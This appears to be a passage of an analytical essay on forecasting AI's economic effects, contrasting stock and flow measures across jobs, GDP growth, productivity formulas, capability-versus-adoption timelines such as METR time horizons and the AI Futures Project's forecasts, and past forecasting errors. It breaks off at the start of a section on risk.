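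Hiring can even fall sharply with no effect on employment. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers. Each year 10 leave and are replaced by new entrants, and 15 move between employers within the occupation, so firms make 25 hires. If only 5 people change employers the next year, hires drop by 40%, to 15, but the occupation still has 100 workers. This matters because departures and hiring have both fallen across the US labor market since 2022. The formula works only with the number of people entering an occupation, which postings and total hires both overstate. AI has also made postings less reliable by making it easier for employers to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

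Announced layoffs mislead in the other direction as well. Suppose a company with 100,000 employees announces 5,000 layoffs, another 6,000 people leave by choice, and it hires 8,000. At a second company of the same size, which announces no layoffs, 6,000 people leave by choice and 3,000 are hired. Both companies end the year with 97,000 employees. Anyone counting announcements would attribute 5,000 lost jobs to AI at the first company and none at the second, though both shrank by 3,000.

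Freelance work is an exception because jobs are short, so a fall in new contracts reduces the total almost immediately. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%.

### Computer science students

What students choose to study affects the workforce after a longer delay. Undergraduate enrollment in US computer and information science programs fell by more than 12% in fall 2026 and by 18% over two years, according to National Student Clearinghouse data released that October. Graduate enrollment fell by 27% over the same two years.

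Enrollment is itself a stock, made up of several years' entrants. If a degree takes four years, the classes had been equal in size, and the 12% drop came entirely from new students, the entering class was about half as large as the one it replaced. Some of the drop probably came from students who changed subject, so the fall in new entrants was likely smaller.

Most students who entered in 2026 will graduate around 2030. Suppose there are 18% fewer computing graduates from then on, computing graduates normally fill half of all programming openings, nobody else fills the gap, and 10% of programmers leave the occupation each year. Hiring then falls by 9%. The number of programmers is about 1% lower after one year and 3.5% lower after five, in the mid-2030s. Treating the 18% as a fall in the number of programmers would overstate the first-year effect about twentyfold.

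Today's cuts in junior hiring will have a similar delayed effect on experienced staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that about 0.8% of juniors were promoted to senior roles each quarter before 2023, so most of those who would have become seniors by now were hired before the cuts. Stable senior employment in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the supply of experienced workers in the 2030s. If that supply shrinks, employment of senior programmers could fall even while employers want more of them, and a forecaster who looked only at the number employed might wrongly conclude that AI had replaced them.

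## Growth forecasts: AI investment, AI capital and adopted tasks

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, is a flow, and economic growth is the change in that flow. AI investment, which is spending on chips, servers, data centers and software, is part of GDP. It adds to growth only when it is higher than in the previous period. The equipment it pays for adds to the stock of AI capital, and the services this capital provides depend on its size.

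The table shows AI investment, AI capital and adopted tasks in a made-up country. GDP is about 100, firms make all the equipment domestically, and a fifth of the AI capital wears out each year.

| Year | AI investment | Its contribution to GDP growth (points) | AI capital at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 6.0 |
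| 4 | 2.2 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 7.6 |

Investment peaks in year 4 but contributes nothing to growth that year. In year 5 it subtracts from growth, although the capital stock is still rising. If the capital yields services worth 35% of its value each year, the larger stock adds about 0.2 points to growth in year 5 and cancels the subtraction. A forecaster who saw only the middle column might conclude that the boom was over by year 4. One who extrapolated from years 1 and 2 would expect half a point of growth every year.

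### AI investment in US growth, 2025–26

Three economists at the Federal Reserve Board, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, estimate how much AI investment adds to US growth. Apart from a small correction for compounding, their formula is

contribution ≈ (investment's share of GDP) × (annualized growth rate of investment)

Investment can keep rising while its contribution to growth falls, as happened with information technology in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that investment in information technology grew at annualized rates of 36%, 20% and 5% in the first three quarters. Its contribution to the growth of private fixed investment fell from 7.6 percentage points to 4.5 and then 1.3, even though by the third quarter the level of investment was about 14% higher than at the end of 2024.

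When an American firm buys a $30,000 server made abroad, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 as an import, because GDP counts only domestic production. The purchase adds nothing to GDP, but it adds the server's full value to the country's stock of AI capital.

*Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (Axios, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists found AI investment added about 0.75 percentage points to annualized growth in the last quarter of 2025 before imports were subtracted and 0.14 points after. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after a 0.45-point subtraction for imports, or about 1.18 points before it. The economy grew at a 2.1% rate that quarter, so AI investment accounted for 35% of growth after subtracting imports and 56% before.

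These percentages are shares of a net change, so they can be as uninformative as the 170% in the town example. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts later, revised data that put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 0.2%. AI investment's contribution to growth, before subtracting imports, would then be almost four times total growth.

US GDP growth rose from 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 to 4.3% in the third, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In an early third-quarter estimate, reported by Wiseman (2026) in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in information processing equipment and 9.6% in software. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related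 investment and AI-related imports roughly cancelled out. The blog's estimates aren't directly comparable with those of Soto and colleagues, because the blog subtracts imports of semiconductors as well as computers, while Soto and colleagues leave out semiconductors and include spending on data centers and power facilities.

AI investment's contribution to growth could shrink even if spending keeps rising. *Proof Pending*, by the investment firm AllianceBernstein, assumes that AI investment adds 1.5 percentage points to growth in 2026 and projects that this will roughly halve by 2030 because spending will grow more slowly.

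Services from AI capital could replace part of investment's contribution to GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that new AI data centers could soon add about as much to GDP through the services they sell as the investment has added. The calculation assumes that data centers stay as busy as they are now and that prices hold. If prices fell by a quarter a year, customers would have to buy a third more each year to keep revenue level.

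### Measuring AI capital

The national accounts have no entry for the stock of AI capital. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) treat it as a combination of software, data and computing equipment, which the accounts record under separate headings. They propose two indicators of how far AI has spread: the share of income that goes to the owners of AI capital, and how fast the cost of using that capital falls.

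Cloud computing distorts AI investment as a measure of which firms use AI. Suppose one bank buys servers for $10 million and runs AI models on them, while another rents the same computing power. Statisticians record $10 million of investment by the first bank. They record the second bank's payments as a running cost, like electricity, and count the servers as the cloud company's investment. Both banks use the same amount of AI capital, but it appears only in the first bank's investment figures.

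Bontadini and colleagues call what the second bank uses its shadow capital. Its size follows from

payments for AI services = (yearly cost of using one unit of capital) × (shadow capital)

The yearly cost of using a unit of capital is its price multiplied by (ρ + δ + π), where ρ is the return the owner requires, δ is the rate at which the capital wears out, and π is how fast its price falls relative to other prices. The draft paper puts a minus sign before π, but by its own definitions the sign should be a plus, because an owner loses money when the equipment gets cheaper. If ρ is 10%, δ is 15% and π is 25%, the yearly cost is 50% of the capital's price, whereas the minus sign would make it zero. At 50%, a bank that pays $5 million a year for AI services is using about $10 million of capital.

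Adding shadow capital to the national total would count the servers twice. Bontadini and colleagues point out that the cloud company's capital is overstated by about as much as its customers' is understated, so the errors roughly cancel across the economy. They don't cancel when cloud companies charge well above their costs. Measured output is still too low in industries that rent AI and too high in the information sector that supplies it, so official data are likely to overstate how concentrated AI's benefits are among technology companies.

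The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts treats some long contracts for dedicated cloud capacity as investment by the customer. Payments per use, which cover most access to AI models, still count as running costs.

Prices also affect the size of the stock, because statisticians convert dollars spent into quantities. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price of a token from leading models fell 24.5% a year between March 2023 and March 2026, or 38.5% a year after adjusting for the models' growing abilities. If firms' spending on tokens stayed flat, the quantity of AI services they bought would rise by 32% a year using unadjusted prices and 63% using adjusted prices. Both trends rest on only 19 model releases. The adjustment also divides the price by a benchmark score with no natural zero, so its size is partly arbitrary. Its direction is more reliable, and it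 means that figures based on unadjusted prices understate the growth of AI capital.

### Acemoglu's formula

Investment figures show what firms spend on AI but not how much more they produce with it. For that, many forecasters use a formula from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, sets it out in the forecast by Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*:

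rise in productivity = (share of the economy's tasks that AI affects) × (average cost saving in those tasks)

Productivity here means total factor productivity. Acemoglu estimated that tasks exposed to AI account for about 20% of GDP and that automating 23% of them would be worthwhile within ten years, which gives 4.6%. With an average cost saving of about 14.4%, productivity rises by

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

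If 4.6% of the economy's costs fall by 14.4%, total costs fall by 0.66%. The 0.66% is for ten years, so it averages about 0.07% a year.

The first number has to be a stock share, because it covers all the tasks in the economy. Suppose a forecaster reads that firms build half of their new workflows around AI and uses 50% instead. The table compares the result with stock shares calculated by assuming that firms rebuild a tenth of their workflows each year.

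| First number in the formula | Share | Rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's share of tasks | 4.6% | 0.66% |
| Share of newly built workflows | 50% | 7.2% |
| Share of all workflows after one year | 4.8% | 0.69% |
| Share of all workflows after ten years | 32% | 4.6% |
| After ten years, if AI affects a third of the tasks in each | 11% | 1.5% |

Using the flow share overstates the first-year gain tenfold. After ten years it overstates the gain by a factor of 1.6, but counting every task in a rebuilt workflow as an AI task triples the estimated gain.

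Acemoglu's 4.6% may already be too low. In the survey behind the earlier estimate of AI's share of work, American workers used generative AI in 5.7% of their work hours in August 2025. The measures differ, since using AI for an hour doesn't necessarily make that hour's work cheaper. But the share of hours was rising fast, and Acemoglu's figure was meant to cover ten years.

### The Penn Wharton forecast

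Arnon keeps Acemoglu's structure and changes the inputs. The forecast puts the exposed share of GDP at 40%, twice Acemoglu's figure, mainly because it includes tasks that AI could do 50–90% of, while Acemoglu counted only tasks it could do at least 90% of. Arnon keeps Acemoglu's assumption that AI will affect 23% of exposed GDP, so AI eventually affects just under 10% of today's GDP. This share grows to about 15% over two decades, and the average saving in labor costs grows from 25% to 40%.

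Arnon also multiplies the long-run gain by an adoption rate, which starts near zero and rises over time. Arnon bases the rate's path on earlier technologies such as the commercial web and cloud computing. In Arnon's comparisons, 40–50% of workers were using a new technology within about ten years of its launch, and adoption then slowed sharply. Generative AI has spread somewhat faster than these technologies did, with 26.4% of workers using it at work in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

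| Period | Average addition to yearly productivity growth | Productivity at the end, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–35 | 0.15 points | 1.5% higher |
| 2035–55 | 0.07 points | nearly 3% higher |
| 2055–75 | 0.04 points | 3.7% higher |

AI's addition to growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades. In the 2050s, productivity would be nearly 3% higher than without AI, and still rising, but someone who looked only at growth rates might conclude that AI's benefits had disappeared.

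The adoption path is the weakest part of the forecast because the adoption rate in the formula is a share of the tasks that firms could profitably automate, while the historical curves measure something broader. For cloud computing, Arnon counts every employee of a firm that uses it. For smartphones at work, an industry counts as an adopter once 2% of its job postings mention the technology.

Arnon's starting point looks too low. Arnon estimates that AI added 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025. In the survey of workers, the share of hours involving generative AI rose by 1.6 points in the nine months to August 2025. If AI saved 25% of those hours, as Arnon assumes, and labor made up 60% of costs, the increase would have added about 0.24 points. Workers may overstate their use, and much of it may save little, but the gain would have to be 24 times smaller to match Arnon's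 estimate. Arnon also leaves out new products and AI's effect on research, and warns that the early data are limited.

### The range of forecasts

Published forecasts differ by more than a factor of 100. The table uses figures collected in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) and in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Besides the forecasts by Acemoglu and Arnon, it includes those from the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries), the bank Goldman Sachs and the economist Anton Korinek.

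| Forecast | What it measures | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Addition to total factor productivity growth | 0.07 points |
| Arnon | Addition to total factor productivity growth | 0.2 points at its peak |
| OECD | Addition to labor productivity growth in highly exposed countries | 0.4–1.3 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | Addition to total factor productivity growth | 0.5–1.3 points |
| Goldman Sachs | Addition to productivity growth | 1.5 points |
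| Korinek | Total growth in one scenario | 18% |

Yearly rates and totals are easy to confuse. Goldman Sachs and Arnon both estimate a gain of 1.5%, but Goldman's figure is for each of ten years, which would make productivity about 16% higher, while Arnon's is the total by 2035. AI Frontiers confuses the two when it describes a "25-fold difference" between Korinek's 18% and an estimate of 0.71% by Acemoglu. The 18% is a yearly rate and the 0.71% is a ten-year total, so the yearly rates differ about 250-fold.

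### Cunningham's argument about capability

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about how it will spread through the economy. Acemoglu's formula gives this some support. If firms automated every exposed task, instead of the 23% that Acemoglu thinks are worth automating, productivity would rise by 20% × 14.4%, or 2.9%, over ten years, which is about 0.3 points a year. Faster adoption alone could not raise that to 18%. A forecaster would have to assume that AI can do many more tasks, saves far more on each one, or speeds up invention.

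Acemoglu, Arnon, and Aghion and Bunel all start from the same classification of tasks, which researchers based on what GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do with supporting software. Arnon allows for larger savings over time but keeps the same list of exposed tasks. Such forecasts mostly estimate the effect of spreading roughly the AI of 2023 through the economy. They are probably much too low as forecasts of AI's total effect by 2035, because AI has improved greatly since 2023.

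Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public to test whether people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about AI capability. They asked for growth forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and for the probability of each scenario. Forecasts differed even when respondents assumed the same scenario. Views on the economic effects of very capable AI explained more of the disagreement about the long run than views on how soon it would arrive.

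In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050 even in the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability. They gave this scenario a 14% chance. With no scenario assumed, the median forecast in every group of forecasters was 2.5%, compared with the 2.0% typical of medium-run government and private forecasts.

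This is good evidence that people can agree about AI's abilities in 2030 and still disagree about growth, but weaker evidence about why they disagree. The scenarios describe AI in 2030 and the growth forecasts extend to 2050, so respondents who imagined different AI progress after 2030 would appear to disagree about economics. "Economic effects" also includes more than adoption, such as whether the steps AI can't do limit total output, as in the weak-link argument about software.

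The two claims may also apply to different parts of the range. AI Frontiers attributes the gap between the OECD and Goldman Sachs forecasts to how much regulation, legal liability and the work of installing new systems slow adoption. That could plausibly account for a factor of about three. The gap between both forecasts and Korinek's depends on whether AI can take on hard tasks and do research. Cunningham's argument therefore looks stronger for the published extremes, and the objection looks stronger for the surveyed experts, most of whom expect growth within the historical range.

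### The productivity J-curve

Productivity can also look worse while firms prepare to use a new technology. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve. Firms need new processes, training and ways of dividing up work before they get much out of a general technology. These are a form of capital because their benefits last for years, but their cost is mostly salaries and the national accounts leave much of it out. While firms are building this capital, the same staff appear to produce less. Once firms finish, output rises with no visible investment to explain it.

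In a hypothetical firm of 100 people, each person-year spent on redesign permanently raises the output of everyone who is producing by 0.5%, starting the next year.

| Year | People redesigning | Gain from earlier redesign | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 96 |
| 2 | 8 | 2% | 94 |
| 3 | 8 | 6% | 98 |
| 4 | 2 | 10% | 108 |
| 5 | 0 | 11% | 111 |

Measured output falls by 6% before ending 11% higher. It rises by about 10% from year 3 to year 4, but most of that comes from six people returning to production. Redesign accounts for under 4%. A forecaster who judged AI by year 2 would think it harmful, and one who extrapolated from year 4 would expect growth that could not continue. The flow of redesign work lowers measured productivity, while the stock of redesigned processes raises it.

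The usual precedent for this kind of lag is the surge in American factory productivity in the 1920s, long after electric motors arrived. Soto and colleagues cite such a lag when they caution that the lack of a large productivity gain by 2026 doesn't rule out one later. Productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but it was already doing so before AI spread, so their data don't show a clear effect of AI.

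The J-curve is hard to disprove because it predicts weak productivity early on, which a disappointing technology would also produce. The two cases differ in whether firms are building the unmeasured capital. If they are, some of the gains are already on the way. Bontadini and colleagues' estimates suggest that firms are investing too little in it, which fits the survey in which only about 28% of organizations using AI had fundamentally redesigned any workflow. If firms are underinvesting, weak productivity in 2026 would mostly reflect work they haven't started, and the delay before the gains arrive would still lie ahead.

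## Timelines: how soon AI can do the work and how soon it does it

Penn Wharton's growth forecast depends on when firms adopt AI, while many of the best-known AI forecasts are about when AI will be able to do a kind of work. Forecasters often give a single year without saying whether they mean capability or adoption. A clearer forecast would separate three dates for each task. The capability date is when the best model can do the task, the flow date is when most new work of that kind uses AI, and the stock date is when most work of that kind, new and existing, does.

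If AI's share of newly built approval processes for small-business loans rises in a straight line from zero on the capability date to 100% ten years later, the flow date is five years after the capability date. The stock date is about twelve years after the capability date if banks rebuild 10% of their processes each year, and about seven years after it if they rebuild 50%. For Google's code, the flow date was autumn 2025, when AI's share of new code reached one half. If 20% of the code is replaced each year, the stock date would be around October 2030.

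Some famous forecasts missed because they confused when AI could do the work with when it would do it. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades public predictions, had settled five of its twelve by August. The only correct one, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, was about capability. Three of the four misses were about use: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The fourth, Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, was about capability. Five results are too few to show a pattern, but they are consistent with use lagging capability.

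### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the most widely quoted measure of AI capability. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, time horizons would reach a working year (2,000 hours) by autumn 2028.

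The time horizon depends only on the best models, so it would be the same if nobody used them. It can help forecast a capability date, but it doesn't bear directly on a flow date or a stock date.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizon measured at any one time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size would shift a forecast by only about four months, because horizons double quickly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes early progress look faster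 than it was, but it doesn't affect the recent trend, which is all above 30 minutes.

A bigger problem is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that need judgment. Its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers. The capability date for judgment-heavy work could therefore be much later than the time-horizon trend suggests.

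Real work may also be harder than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's doubling rate, a 33-fold gap is about 18 months of progress. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark horizons from June to October.

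Part of this gap probably comes from Naam's method, which converts general benchmark scores into time horizons. It gives the best model in September a horizon of 26.7 hours, apparently at 80% success. METR later measured about the same horizon at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon.

### The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, gave the most detailed well-known forecast of fast progress. They are part of the AI Futures Project, and 2027 was their single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, though their median dates were later. The group now forecasts three milestones, all of them capability dates:

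- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using it.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

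The main reason for the change was METR's study of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate (1.3 to 3 times was plausible) and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They then extend several trends to the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher.

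| Method | Evidence | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in staff speedup | Staff's own reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in automation | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speedup per point on a capability index | Benchmark scores and staff reports | July or December 2027 |
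| The group's full model | METR's 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

Of this evidence, only benchmark scores and the pace of progress measure the frontier directly. Staff reports and automation levels measure AI use within leading laboratories, and none of the evidence measures use in the wider economy. The group's earlier *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) did include AI companies' revenue, which depends on outside customers.

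The five dates don't independently confirm one another, because several depend on evidence from Anthropic. That evidence is also hard to check, since the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The low end of METR's range is an AI speedup of only about 1.2-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7-fold by November at less than 4%. Either that model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and the group assumes the model was wrong.

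The 1.7-fold speedup is five months ahead of the 2025 scenario, but other measures have been behind it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast, and later raised the estimate to 75%.

### Why laboratories need not wait for the wider economy

In most of the economy, adopting AI means buying it, fitting it to old systems and reorganizing work around it. An AI laboratory already has the model, often months before anyone else, and its staff can build the tools they need. Its stock of work also turns over quickly. If research projects last three months, the turnover rate is 400% a year, and AI's share of all projects lags its share of new ones by about three months. The capability, flow and stock dates could then fall within a year of one another.

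The leading AI laboratories employ very few people. Suppose 20,000 people do research there. They would make up about 0.01% of the roughly 160 million people employed in the United States. AI could replace all of them while barely changing its share of all work, so a forecaster tracking only that share would miss the change.

The forecast depends on whether AI that improves AI research then speeds up its own improvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three steps: better models supply more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second step is the hardest to judge, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Davidson thinks the roughly twofold speedup so far rules out a strong version of this computing limit, but not a limit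 that takes effect later.

The weak-link argument about software also applies to research. If each step of research has to wait for the others, AI can produce a 1.7-fold speedup only by speeding up steps that used to take at least 41% of the time (1 − 1/1.7). If coding took 30% of the time, faster coding alone would speed up research at most 1.43-fold. So if METR's estimate is right, either AI is helping with much more than writing code or coding was a large part of the work.

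Laboratories still depend on the wider economy for money. If customers adopted AI too slowly for their spending to fund more chips, research could slow even in a laboratory that had automated most of its work.

### AI as Normal Technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took a long time to transform economies. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products each happen at their own speed, and they expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. This is a forecast of a stock date, so it doesn't conflict with a capability date of 2027 for automated research.

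In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, and that nothing companies achieve in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organization that will study what limits AI's effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the transformation of society more than capabilities will.

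Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where each new drug would still need years of clinical trials even if AI found drugs much faster. They treat such limits as something people can change, and ask how to make trials faster. In terms of the turnover equation, they expect institutions to set the turnover rate and want institutions to raise it.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that the framework's exception will happen soon. The group expects recursive self-improvement to begin within 2–10 years and to produce AI so capable that arguments about what it can't do become moot. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, makes some of the same points with newer evidence. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement to where each side expects progress to happen. In *AI 2027*, progress happens largely inside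 a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to come from a cycle of research and real-world use.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that automated research is close. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Together with METR's results on judgment, these rejections are some evidence against a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They are weaker evidence about the models laboratories use internally, which may be more capable than public ones.

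History supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that use lags behind ability. Electric motors took decades to spread through American factories, and when electric cars made up almost all new car sales in Norway, they were still only a third of the fleet. But neither technology could speed up its own adoption. Coding agents already rewrite old software faster than people can, which raises the turnover rate. The main open question is whether a much more capable AI could do the same for hospitals, courts or building sites, where many of the delays come from rules, physical work and people's reluctance to change.

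### How fast households and businesses adopt

Epoch AI's 2025 study of adoption gives another way to estimate stock dates. In its fitted trend, the time a technology took to reach 70% of US households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. Extending the trends to ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives about 8 years to reach 10% and 13 to reach 70%. But about 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly within two years of its release, and 30% did six months after that, roughly four times as fast as the trend.

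Most of the technologies in the study were consumer electronics, and the researchers left out any that had not reached 70% in their data, which makes the typical path look faster. The ChatGPT figures also count people rather than households. In addition, a household could buy a microwave without throwing anything away, so the turnover of old equipment did not limit adoption. People can likewise open a ChatGPT account without replacing anything, but a company adopting new core software has to replace the old system.

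These shares also don't measure intensity of use. In April 2025 only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it, and the rest mostly used weaker models or had tight limits on the best ones.

Epoch AI also fitted an S-shaped curve to Ramp's payment data, reweighted to match the mix of American businesses by sector. The share of firms paying for AI was approaching 40% in mid-2025, and the curve projected about 80% by 2028. Ramp's own figure, without that reweighting, was 55.9% in September 2026. Reweighting would probably lower it, because Ramp's customers include a large share of technology and finance firms, which adopt AI early.

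Ramp's unweighted figures give a slightly later date. They rose from 44.8% in October 2025 to 56.8% a year later. If the share kept rising at this pace along an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%, it would reach 80% in early 2029. Ramp's change of method in June 2026 may account for some of the rise, in which case the date would be later.

Both dates are for a share of firms, not a share of work, so neither is a forecast of when AI will do most work.

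### Why most forecasts were too slow

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The table sorts some of the forecasts by what they measure.

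| Quantity | What it measures | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test | Best model | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Best model | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Best model | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
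| Share of work done with AI | All work | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Sales | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and jobs | Whole economy | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Forecasters made their largest errors about what the best models could do. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Forecasters did much better on the stock measures. They were right about GDP and jobs, and their forecast for the share of work was too low by a factor of only 1.4. However, the 5.7% appears to be the August 2025 figure for work hours, so the share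 at the end of the year was probably higher.

Reliance on slow-moving stock measures explains little of the error directly, because a test score has no installed base to slow its changes. Todd gives two other reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether a recent speedup would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, and longer than going from 10% to 12%.

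Todd's first mistake resembles a stock error. A long-run trend is an average of past rates of progress, just as a stock share is an average of past flow shares, so it lags whenever progress speeds up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows the same problem. From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year, which implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued. By March, the best model's estimated horizon had jumped from about 5 hours to about 12, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low. In November, the longest horizon on METR's harder tasks was 27 hours, which is above the forecast but well within the 15–40 hours Cotra had thought likely.

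Slow-moving measures may also have had an indirect effect, because people who saw little change in GDP, jobs or daily life could have taken this as a sign that AI itself was improving slowly. In the same month that OpenAI published its Millennium Prize solution, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert still called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026). Todd's scoring can't test this explanation, because it doesn't record what forecasters based their numbers on. Asking forecasters for a capability date, a flow date and a stock date for the same task would show whether they expect the three to move together.

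## Risk: new systems and systems already in use

The harm a technology does in a year comes from every unit in use, old and new, so risk might seem to call for stock shares. But units of different ages are rarely equally dangerous. A unit can be a car, a line of code or a copy of an AI model. If n(a) is the number of units in use that are a years old, and h(a) is the chance that a unit of that age causes harm within a year, then the exposure, or expected number of harmful units in a year, is

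exposure = n(0)·h(0) + n(1)·h(1) + n(2)·h(2) + …

Each term covers one vintage. The table gives the share of exposure that comes from units less than a year old.

| Units under a year old, as a share of the stock | New units 10 times as risky | All equally risky | Old units 10 times as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
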